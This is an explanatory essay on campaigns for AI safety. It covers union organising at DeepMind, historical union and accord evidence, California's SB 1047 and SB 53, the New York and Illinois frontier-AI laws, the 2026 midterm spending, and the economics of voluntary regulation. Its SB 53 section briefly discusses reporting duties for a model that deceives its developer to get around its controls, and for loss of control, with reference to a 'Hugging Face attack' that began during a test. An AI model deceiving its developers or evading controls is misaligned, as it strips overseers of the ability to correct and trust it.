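The talks went badly. According to Bot Mutiny, John Chadfield, the union's national officer for technology, told WIRED that management had left the matter to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee. The organisers emailed all UK staff the same day, asking them to vote and saying they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed".

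By 1 December the ballot still had no date, though Steinhorn reported that it would come soon. Before the ballot, the Central Arbitration Committee must accept the application and settle the bargaining unit. It accepts most applications, according to its *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026). In one recent case, its *Recognition Decision* (2026) on a railway services company came 134 days after the union applied. At that pace DeepMind's staff would have an answer in late March 2027, but a contested case at a large company could take longer.

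WIRED reports that the union would represent roughly 1,000 staff in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives a figure of 1,200 employees in London. The higher figure probably covers the whole London office, and the lower one only the jobs named in the application. But Steinhorn writes that the union would negotiate for all 1,200, so one of the figures may be out of date. The difference hardly affects the unions' chances, because it only raises the number of members they need from 100 to 120. The committee will settle the number of employees when it defines the unit.

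According to Steinhorn, DeepMind answers the demand about refusing projects by arguing that the law allows staff to negotiate over holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts and technologies they work on. This is broadly right about what the law can force the company to discuss, but it is not a reason to refuse a voluntary agreement. Staff may be able to get such an agreement indirectly. A union that must approve a pay deal every year can signal that its members would accept a smaller rise in return for a right to refuse military work.

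British courts do not usually enforce a collective agreement between a union and an employer, so staff would want the right to decline a project written into each person's employment contract. That right would protect only the people who use it, so if 50 researchers declined to work on a targeting system and 50 others were willing, Google could still build it.

The unions might also lose. In late November, staff at Rockstar, the studio that makes the Grand Theft Auto games, voted against a recognition deal (Kerr, 2026, *Rockstar workers vote against union recognition deal*). But organisers now find it easier to reach their colleagues. A new legal right of access led Google to admit Prospect, a different union, to offices including its King's Cross site in London (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). Steinhorn's sources also thought DeepMind had become reluctant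 to fight the union hard since Sofia Liguori resigned.

### Scott Alexander's case for unions

In *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (November 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AI researchers are scarce enough to have leverage whatever the law says. Labour law sets out what an employer must do even for staff it could easily replace, but a company that can't train its next model without a particular 200 people has reason to listen to them on any subject. The *Mackay Radio* decision allows employers to hire permanent replacements for strikers, but the company may not be able to find any.

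DeepMind's staff make the same point. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need continuous maintenance, so their makers "cannot afford strikes". Staff at OpenAI have also won an argument without a union. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute, drawing on internal Slack messages.

If the leverage comes from scarcity, a union would mainly add organisation. Unlike a petition, it leaves staff with elected representatives, legal advice and a way to act again after the first dispute. The law plays a smaller part by making it illegal to fire people for joining.

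Critics have several reasons to doubt that staff would use this leverage. One, given in the LessWrong post, is unvested shares, which employees receive only if they stay at the company. Suppose 500 researchers each have $4 million of shares that vest evenly over four years. If vesting stopped during a strike, together they would lose about $42 million a month, far more than most strike funds could replace. A commenter replied that a union contract could include the right to keep vesting during a strike. That is possible, but staff would have to win the contract first, and any strike before then would lack that protection. A better reply is that a strike need not be long, since a company in the middle of a training run might give way within days if it believed the strikers would hold out.

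Visas are a harder problem, though American immigration rules give strikers some protection. People on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, do not break its terms just by striking, but those whose jobs end usually have only 60 days to find another sponsor. It is less clear what happens to a striker whom the company has permanently replaced. A union could bargain for help with visas, as the same commenter suggested, and could leave the most exposed members out of a strike. Leaving them out would shift more of the risk to citizens, who may be willing to accept it.

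Automation may remove the scarcity on which Alexander's argument depends. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* made this case in May, and Jacobin's *Tech Workers’ Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026) reports that AI has already weakened technology workers in general. Supporters see this prospect as a reason to hurry. A contract signed while researchers are scarce would bind the company until it expired, even if they became easy to replace in the meantime. But American union contracts often last about three years, and a union with no leverage would get much worse terms the next time. Organisers who want lasting protection would therefore have to win something that outlives the contract, such as a change in how the company is governed.

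Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer, disagreed with much of the LessWrong post's legal argument, which made its author less pessimistic after publication. But none of these legal points shows what a union's members would want.

### Members who prefer speed

A union acts on its members' priorities, and they may care more about their jobs or shares than about caution. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Could unions be an underrated driver for AI safety policy?* doubted that workers would care as much about safety as management does. The OpenAI staff who forced out their own board in 2023 are an example. If most of a developer's staff want to win the AI race, a union could make the company less careful by giving that majority more influence.

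A participant in a related discussion, *Unions for AI safety?*, replied that they could not think of a union that had pushed for faster development. But unions have defended dangerous products. In the 1990s and 2000s, the United Auto Workers sided with carmakers against stricter fuel economy standards because its members feared for their jobs.

Another participant in that discussion pointed out that if cautious staff all move to the most careful company, unions at other companies will have fewer members who care about safety. Employers may also stop hiring people who seem likely to slow them down.

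A union can protect members who are worried about AI even when most of their colleagues disagree with them, because a rule against unfair dismissal covers everyone. This makes protection for individuals a more dependable goal than a union policy on when to release models. I think this is the strongest argument for unions, though it is more modest than the argument that staff should take control of the technology.

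### Coal mines

Coal mining provides some of the best evidence on whether unions make dangerous work safer. Alison Morantz's *Coal Mine Safety* (2013) compared unionised and non-unionised underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. It used the injury reports that mines must file with the federal government, and adjusted for other differences, such as mine size.

Union mines had 14 to 32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29 to 83% fewer deaths than non-union mines. The range for deaths is wide because deaths are rare, so a few more or fewer can change the estimate a lot. The gap was greatest at larger mines.

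Union mines also reported *more* injuries in total. Morantz attributes this to their miners being more willing to report minor ones. She therefore relied on deaths and traumatic injuries, which a mine can't easily hide. AI researchers should expect the same problem. A developer with a strong union might report more safety incidents than its rivals because its staff were less afraid to mention them.

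Miners did not choose at random which mines to unionise, so other differences between the mines could explain part of the gap. Earlier studies of the 1970s and 1980s had not found that unions made mines safer. But unions could plausibly have this effect. Federal law lets miners' representatives accompany inspectors, and the main union's contracts have allowed safety committees to pull miners out of an area in imminent danger. These committees could act before an accident without managers' agreement. No AI company has given its staff a comparable power over a training run.

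### Two agreements in Bangladesh

Morantz compared union and non-union workplaces. Bangladesh's garment industry allows a comparison between a binding agreement that unions signed and a programme that companies ran themselves.

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building, which housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks a group of mostly European clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with two global union federations. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies stayed out and in July launched their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

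| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | Brands and unions, with equal votes | Companies, with some outside directors |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| Could unions take a brand to arbitration? | Yes | No |
| What happened after five years | Brands and unions agreed a successor | Closed at the end of 2018 |

Both programmes inspected factories, published results and cut off suppliers that refused to make repairs. Both also reported that their factories had finished roughly nine-tenths of the repairs by the end of 2018. The Alliance's similar result on this measure is some evidence against the view that only a union-backed agreement can work.

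One explanation is that outside pressure made the Alliance less than purely voluntary. Its members had just watched their competitors sign the stricter Accord, and campaigners compared the two programmes at every stage. The Alliance might have done much less without the Accord, but nobody can test this because the two ran side by side and used similar inspection standards.

The Accord's advantage was that brands could not easily back out. In 2016 the unions took two brands to arbitration, accusing them of failing to make suppliers fix hazards on time. Both brands settled, one of them for $2.3 million. Unlike the White House and Seoul pledges on AI, the Accord allowed someone other than the company to decide that it had broken its promise and make it pay.

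### What Hollywood's writers won

The Writers Guild of America has already bargained over AI. Its members, who write for film and television, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. The contract that ended the strike set several conditions on the studios' use of generative AI:

- AI cannot count as a writer, and a studio can't treat its output as source material to reduce a writer's pay or credit.
- A studio cannot require a writer to use AI. A writer who wants to use it needs the studio's consent.
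- A studio must tell a writer if any material it hands over came from AI.

The Guild reserved the right to challenge the training of AI on its members' scripts, but did not win a ban on it. Every condition concerns the writers' own pay, credit or working methods. The contract doesn't address what AI might do to audiences, and the studios could have refused to discuss that.

The major studios negotiate together, so the deal bound rivals to the same terms at the same time, and no studio put itself at a disadvantage by accepting them. If AI developers agreed among themselves to slow their race, they would risk breaking competition law. American courts exempt many agreements reached through collective bargaining, because otherwise any industry-wide wage deal could be illegal. The exemption mainly covers wages, hours and working conditions, so it would probably not protect a joint promise to delay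 new models. It might protect an industry-wide right to refuse unsafe work, but winning that right would take unions at several developers, and no developer yet has a union with bargaining rights.

### When the danger falls on other people

Miners who insist on a stronger roof are protecting themselves, but most of the harms that people fear from AI would fall on people other than the staff who build it. If a model helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, for example, the victims are patients. The Bangladesh agreements, like the miners' demands, protected the workers themselves, so neither example shows that unions protect outsiders.

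Some hazards at AI companies do affect staff. Tech Policy Press' *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* describes Meta employees who objected to the company collecting data about them and began organising with the same union branch as DeepMind's staff. As a concession, Meta let them pause the collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. Such complaints are the easiest for a union to take up, but they have little to do with whether the company's models are safe.

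AI researchers have a selfish reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill everyone, including them. Their incentive is weaker than a miner's incentive to seek a stronger mine roof, because the miner gets a large share of the benefit, while a researcher gets one part in eight billion of the benefit of a safer model and may bear much of the cost through lower pay. Chemical companies that joined their industry's voluntary programme showed the same pattern, having fewer accidents but polluting more.

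Hospitals are a closer comparison, because nurses bargain over conditions that also affect patients. In *The Effect of Registered Nurses' Unions on Heart-Attack Mortality*, Michael Ash and Jean Ann Seago (2004) found that death rates among heart-attack patients in California were about 5.5% lower at hospitals with unionised nurses. They allowed for differences between patients and hospitals, but, as with the mines, the union may not explain the whole gap. Having more time for each patient makes nurses' jobs easier, so their interests overlap with those of patients. The same is true of AI staff who want more time for testing before a launch. But union members would have only their consciences as a reason to demand that a company turn down a profitable customer.

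A strike can also endanger the people who depend on the strikers' work. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Jonathan Gruber and Samuel Kleiner, 2012) found that patients admitted during nurses' strikes in New York State over two decades were about 18% more likely to die in hospital. If the AI company staff who watch for misuse and repair broken safeguards walked out while the models kept running, the strike could cause the harm it was meant to prevent. A union could avoid this by keeping those people at work, as hospital unions often do with emergency staff, and limiting the strike to work on the next model.

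## How public campaigns become law

Unions can bargain for the people who build AI, but hospital patients and people living near data centres have no employer to bargain with. They need a law to bind every developer at once. A new law often begins when a campaign group finds a legislator to introduce its specific proposal. The affected companies object, and the legislator trims the bill until enough colleagues, and the governor or president, will accept it. An agency then has to enforce the final version. California has tried twice to regulate frontier AI this way, and the first attempt failed.

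### California's first attempt

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. Californians call the outside groups that propose a bill its sponsors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* lists three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth organisation. Labour organisations and some technology companies also backed the bill.

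The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a computing-power threshold. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) explains that developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid disasters such as mass-casualty attacks, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to *SB 53* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025). None of the companies' voluntary frameworks lets a public official enforce such a rule.

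Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, along with much of the technology industry. They argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development, and OpenAI added that national security was a federal matter. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that few people would build on a freely available model that its developer might have to switch off. Two prominent Democrats in Congress, Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, also criticised the bill, and Lofgren said AI safety science was too undeveloped to support its requirements. University researchers called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical" in a signed statement quoted in CalChamber Alert's *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill* (2024). Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, calling it a bare minimum. Anthropic gave it measured support after Wiener accepted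 some of the company's amendments.

Wiener had already weakened the bill to get it passed. The amended version required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. He dropped criminal penalties for perjury, replaced a planned state oversight division with a nine-member board, and limited what the attorney general could do before any harm occurred.

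California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". But he objected that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill didn't consider whether a model was being used for something risky.

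### The version that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The group's June 2025 report recommended making companies disclose more about their risks and safeguards, and Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to match.

Nearly 50 organisations registered support for SB 53, including the California Federation of Labor Unions. Anthropic also supported it. The eight registered opponents were all business associations. No frontier developer registered opposition under its own name, though several of the associations represent large technology companies.

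The smaller side still won many concessions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists changes that Wiener made to meet opponents' concerns, among them:

- He removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- He cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- He raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million a year.
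- He let companies keep their risk assessments for models in internal use from the public, though they must send the state a confidential summary.
- He took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers.

Encode told CalMatters that the governor's office also helped shape the final amendments (*Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*). The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 7, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The law took effect in January 2026.

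Newsom's stated reasons don't fully explain why he signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. He had complained that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, but SB 53 also applies only to models above a threshold of computing power, and most of its duties apply only to companies with high revenues. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 requires much less of the companies it covers. After failing to get the stronger bill enacted, the campaign got a weaker one through by keeping the same legislative author and two of the three sponsors, and by incorporating a leading critic's recommendations.

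### Three state laws

New York and Illinois soon followed. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that a first violation can now cost a company at most $1 million, down from $10 million in the version the legislature passed, and later ones at most $3 million, down from $30 million. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026.

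The table draws on the text of the California act in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and on two summaries by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
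| Who has the main duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | The same |
| What they must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | The same, plus audit reports |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
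| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

Each state's law also has something the others lack. New York gave its financial regulator broad power to write further rules, and the largest developers must pay for the office that does so. Only Illinois requires audits. California's law came first and served as a model for the other two. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Since developers want to sell in all three, the laws work much like a national standard.

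### What a legal duty changes

In passing SB 53, California's legislature found that the leading developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. A large developer can now be fined for having no framework, for breaking the one it has published, or for making a materially false statement about its compliance. If it changes the framework significantly, it has 30 days to publish the new text and justify the change. In Bovens's terms, a forum the company did not choose can now impose a consequence.

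Under SB 53, the company still writes its own standard. The act requires it to describe how it sets danger thresholds and what safeguards it applies, but does not say where the thresholds should be or let the state block a release. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, stresses that the act creates no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

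Making a framework binding may also lead companies to promise less in it. If a company can be fined for skipping a test it promised, its lawyers will prefer vague wording such as "we may run further tests where appropriate". Anthropic already keeps its California framework separate from its more ambitious Responsible Scaling Policy, so the act does not necessarily bind the company to that policy.

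Illinois's audits have the same weakness. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. An auditor can so catch a company that skips its own tests, but a company with undemanding tests could easily pass the audit.

SB 53 requires companies to report only a narrow set of incidents. A company must report a theft of model weights or a loss of control if either causes death or injury. It must also report any harm from a risk that the act counts as catastrophic. Even if nobody is hurt, it must report a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face attack, which began during a test, so whether the act would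 require a company to report a similar attack depends on how a lawyer reads the deception rule.

When companies do report incidents, the public learns little about them. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The secrecy is meant to protect against attackers, who could learn from a detailed report how to repeat an incident, but it leaves voters relying on officials to notice when a company's account doesn't make sense.

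### What the movements ask for

The California laws came from small professional groups that worked on the details of a bill. Larger movements usually ask for something simpler and more drastic.

PauseAI, a grassroots group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, organises protests and wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models until developers can show that the models are safe. ControlAI, which started in Britain, concentrates on briefing legislators individually and asking them to support binding rules on the most powerful systems. It also wants governments to prohibit *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

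*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. A wide range of organisations endorsed it, including PauseAI, ControlAI, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions. The Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America also signed, though they would agree on little else. A coalition this broad is hard for either party to dismiss. It may be harder to hold together over a particular bill, because a teachers' union and a group worried about human extinction could have very different priorities.

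Team Human tries to reach people who don't follow politics. Its page, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, lists YouTube creators with more than 300 million subscribers between them, including the engineer Mark Rober and the science channel Kurzgesagt. The audience is smaller than that because many people subscribe to several of these channels. Supporters sign a statement calling for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Team Human also wants governments to track AI chips and set up an international watchdog modelled on the one for nuclear energy.

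The creators gave different reasons for signing. One cited the Hugging Face attack, another the environment and a third misinformation. Having varied reasons helps a campaign grow, but legislators may find it easy to satisfy some supporters with a law on deepfakes and leave the rest with nothing.

Team Human also points out that the heads of four leading AI companies have called for a slowdown. Campaigners disagree about how to treat such allies. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, titled its statement *don’t trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026).

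Opponents of data centres have a more modest aim, usually to stop or restrict one near their homes. In February the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of farmland and other rural land for a data centre. Residents collected enough signatures to force a vote, and on 3 November about 80% of voters chose to overturn the decision (Lundry, 2026, *Data Center Doldrums*).

Lundry counted 47 local measures on data centres in ten states that day, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them (other counts give 40 out of 41), typically with about 77% of the vote. The only loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects.

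Olson's theory helps explain why these campaigns do so well. The people living around a proposed site are a fairly small group, and each has a lot to lose, so collecting signatures is worth the effort. By contrast, a safer frontier model would benefit billions of people, but each only a little. Residents can also often vote on the project directly, without waiting for a legislature.

These votes may slow AI development more than any of the three state laws. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data-centre capacity. But a developer that can't build a data centre in Ohio may build one elsewhere, and moving would not make its models safer.

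### Money in the 2026 midterms

On the same day, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. It was the first general election in which rival groups linked to AI companies had spent heavily, mainly through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that super PACs backed by AI companies and investors set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

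Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its backing from Anthropic and the company's staff. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. The company gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that it spend none of the money on elections. Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against candidates they saw as too close to the industry. Their backers include teachers' unions and technology workers.

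The side that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million and the other side spent $27.9 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a combined figure of $79 million from a different tracker.

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

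After that, the networks spent more cautiously. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

Public First's Democrats generally won and its Republicans mostly lost. The winners included Scott Wiener, who takes SB 53's approach to Congress. All ten candidates targeted by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together lost, but most were Republicans in a year when their party lost more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the swing against Republicans. A fairer test would compare the targeted Republicans with similar ones whom nobody targeted.

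The results probably matter most for their effect on what legislators believe. Legislators who believed a network could end their careers would be afraid to introduce a bill, even if the network never spent money against them. Hashim expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's super PACs after November.

### Did AI move votes?

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centres shaped the 2026 midterms, because a majority of voters told exit pollsters they were a top issue. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also thinks opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Hashim disagrees, writing that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local contests. Lundry thinks people voted on the cost of living, and that data centres were the part of it they could see.

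Much of the disagreement comes from how pollsters asked the question. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that when the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan looked at what drove people's votes, AI came last, at 1%. Both figures can be right, because a voter may count prices, health care, immigration and AI as major factors but can pick only one as the most important. NBC's figure shows how many people cared about AI, but Buchanan's is a better guide to how many might have switched sides over AI alone.

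Buchanan's firm also asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, and they put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. So most people seem to want regulation without making it their first priority. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) takes a sensible middle position, that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and a feeling that government serves the wealthy.

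Polls on particular policies need the same care. Team Human cites a September survey by Data for Progress, a left-leaning polling group, in which 68% of voters backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. People can support this in a survey without giving anything up. Gallup tested the trade-off more directly in 2025 by asking Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, and developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. About 80% chose the rules. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities opposed data centres in their own community, but this is a separate issue, since people can object to a data centre nearby and still use a chatbot every day.

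Wording may affect real votes too. In Lundry's count, the side favouring restrictions averaged 76% when the ballot used the words "data center" and 64% when it didn't. But only nine measures left the words out, and one of them was Harwood's. The other eight averaged about 69%, so one small town accounts for over a third of the gap.

### Objections to relying on legislation

Legislatures are slow. Wiener's first bill would have required annual audits from 2026, and the first state to require them will do so in 2028. Anthropic, by comparison, revises its safety policy several times a year. A legislature can partly solve this by letting an agency update the rules, as New York has done. Companies may also start preparing before a law takes effect. Neither would probably reassure someone who expects the most dangerous systems to arrive before 2028.

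*Industry money can defeat or weaken a bill.* The midterms suggest that it works poorly in elections when the public is paying attention. It may work better while politicians settle the details of a bill, which few voters follow. Legislators removed the audit requirement from SB 53. After the RAISE Act passed the legislature, Governor Hochul negotiated changes that cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths. Both bills were weakened before the industry's super PACs had fought a general election. Campaigners now have wealthy backers of their own, but if Anthropic helps to fund the movement for regulation, its rivals can argue that the rules are meant to suit Anthropic.

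*The fines are low.* The New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes under the RAISE Act "modest". The smallest company with the full set of duties has about $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is 0.2% of that. In the two-company game, a penalty deters rushing only if it exceeds the gain from rushing, and an early launch could easily be worth more than $1 million. Supporters can reply that fines apply to each violation, and that a court case would produce evidence and press coverage. A court case is a serious threat to a company that depends on customers' trust, but less so to one that already has a bad reputation.

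*Governments lack expertise.* California's justice department expected to need eight staff to enforce SB 53, at about $2 million a year. These lawyers, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries would have to judge the work of some of the best-paid researchers in the world. Governments could hire more specialists, or require companies to admit independent evaluators who already have the skills. Illinois has taken a step toward the second option with its audits, though their usefulness will depend largely on who the auditors are.

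*The federal government may override state AI laws.* President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", and has asked Congress to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to act. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law in place of SB 1047. He and many campaigners worry that Congress might cancel the state laws and replace them with little.

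After the midterms, Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, a proposal from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte. He thinks the stronger bill could require testing and government approval for the most powerful models. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to act. But the president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. On Hashim's most optimistic early count of 56 Democratic senators and 261 representatives, an override would need the votes of 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House. Democrats may also be divided, as Irwin and her colleagues point out that many different types of Democrat won, with little consensus on AI.

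*Rivals abroad may ignore the rules.* New York's law covers any frontier developer that makes its models available in the state, wherever it is based, but the state would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. Many foreign developers may also earn too little for the main duties to apply to them. The present laws still put American companies at little disadvantage, because publishing a framework and reporting incidents hardly slows a company down. SB 53's sponsors likewise called its requirements minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily. The objection would be much stronger against a law that made American companies pause, which is why Team Human wants China and other countries to slow down at the same time.

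Construction unions have often supported data centres that local residents oppose, because building them provides well-paid work for electricians, ironworkers and other trades. This divides the labour movement on the issue where the public is most active. But unions need not be divided over the safety of AI models. The ironworkers' council in California supported SB 53, and requiring developers to report dangerous incidents does not threaten ironworkers' jobs the way a ban on new data centres could.

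## Whether voluntary safety work weakens or strengthens political action

The leading developers had published their own safety policies before California passed SB 53. Legislators may have learned from those policies what to ask for, or the policies may have reassured enough people to keep the law weak. Researchers have found evidence of both effects, most of it in environmental policy, where companies have offered voluntary measures for decades.

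### How an offer can stop a campaign

*Heading off regulation* means adopting voluntary measures to weaken pressure for a stricter law. Industries sometimes admit to doing this. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes an official of the home appliance manufacturers' association who thought the only way to avoid government regulation was "to move faster than the government".

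Their model has three stages. In the first, companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. In the second, the public sees what they have done and decides whether to pay the cost of organising and lobbying for a stricter rule. If it does, the companies lobby against it, and the balance of pressure determines the rule. In the third, the companies make and sell their goods.

Suppose a law on AI safety would be worth 50 to the public and would cost 30 to campaign for. If the campaign is sure to succeed, the public's net gain is 20. A company now offers voluntary measures worth 21. The law would add only 29 to what the public already has, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so nobody campaigns. The public ends up with 21 instead of 20, and the company avoids the law's remaining requirements.

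More generally, if a law is worth *L* and a campaign costs *C*, an offer worth *v* stops the campaign when *L − v* is less than *C*, that is, when *v* is greater than *L − C*. Since the public would have gained *L − C* by campaigning, any offer that stops the campaign leaves them slightly better off. The next table shows how the offer depends on the cost of campaigning.

| Cost of campaigning | Public's net gain from a campaign | Offer needed to stop it | Likely result |
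|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | None | The company offers nothing |
| 30 | 20 | Just over 20 | The company offers about 21 |
| 5 | 45 | Just over 45 | The company may prefer to fight the law |

Companies offer the most voluntary action when campaigning is cheap enough to be a real threat, but not so cheap that only a very expensive offer would prevent it. Maxwell and colleagues therefore conclude that if a government subsidises campaigners too generously, companies may give up on voluntary measures, and both sides may end up worse off after an expensive fight.

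A company can also lobby so that a smaller offer is enough to stop the campaign. If lobbying cuts the campaign's chance of success to 80%, an offer worth just over 12.5 is enough. That offer leaves slightly less than 37.5 to gain, and an 80% chance of gaining it is worth less than the campaign's cost of 30. A company that publishes a safety policy while paying lobbyists to oppose a bill may therefore be following a single strategy.

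Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release was unregulated in the United States. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States where more people belonged to conservation groups had lower releases, even after the researchers allowed for the possibility that pollution makes people join. This suggests that companies were responding to the threat of a law. But a federal requirement to publish these releases took effect in 1987, so companies may have made some of the cuts to avoid embarrassment.

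If the theory is right, voluntary safety practices can't fully replace political action, because companies offer them only when the public could plausibly campaign. The top row of the table shows what happens when the public can't.

### When a company takes its offer back

The public's small gain depends on the assumption that the company cannot withdraw its measures. Maxwell and colleagues were thinking of commitments such as a cleaner production process built into a factory, but an AI developer can quickly rewrite its safety policy.

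Suppose the company in the example withdraws its measures once the campaigners have disbanded. If a new campaign would still cost 30, the public can start again and has lost only time. But a new campaign may cost more, because volunteers may have moved on and the legislator who would have introduced the bill may have left office. If it would cost 55, a law worth 50 is no longer worth campaigning for. The public gets nothing, when it could have gained 20 by ignoring the company's original offer.

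Thomas Lyon is more optimistic in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003), a plain-language account of the theory. He argues that the public is unlikely to suffer, because citizens who accept a voluntary measure keep the political resources they would have spent and can use them later. This is truer of money than of public alarm after an accident, which fades whether or not anyone uses it.

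Google's promise not to develop AI for weapons is an example of this danger, although the campaigners wanted a change in company policy rather than a law. The promise helped to end the staff revolt of 2018. By the time Google dropped it in 2025, staff had lost many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise, and a much smaller share of them signed the next year's letter against military work.

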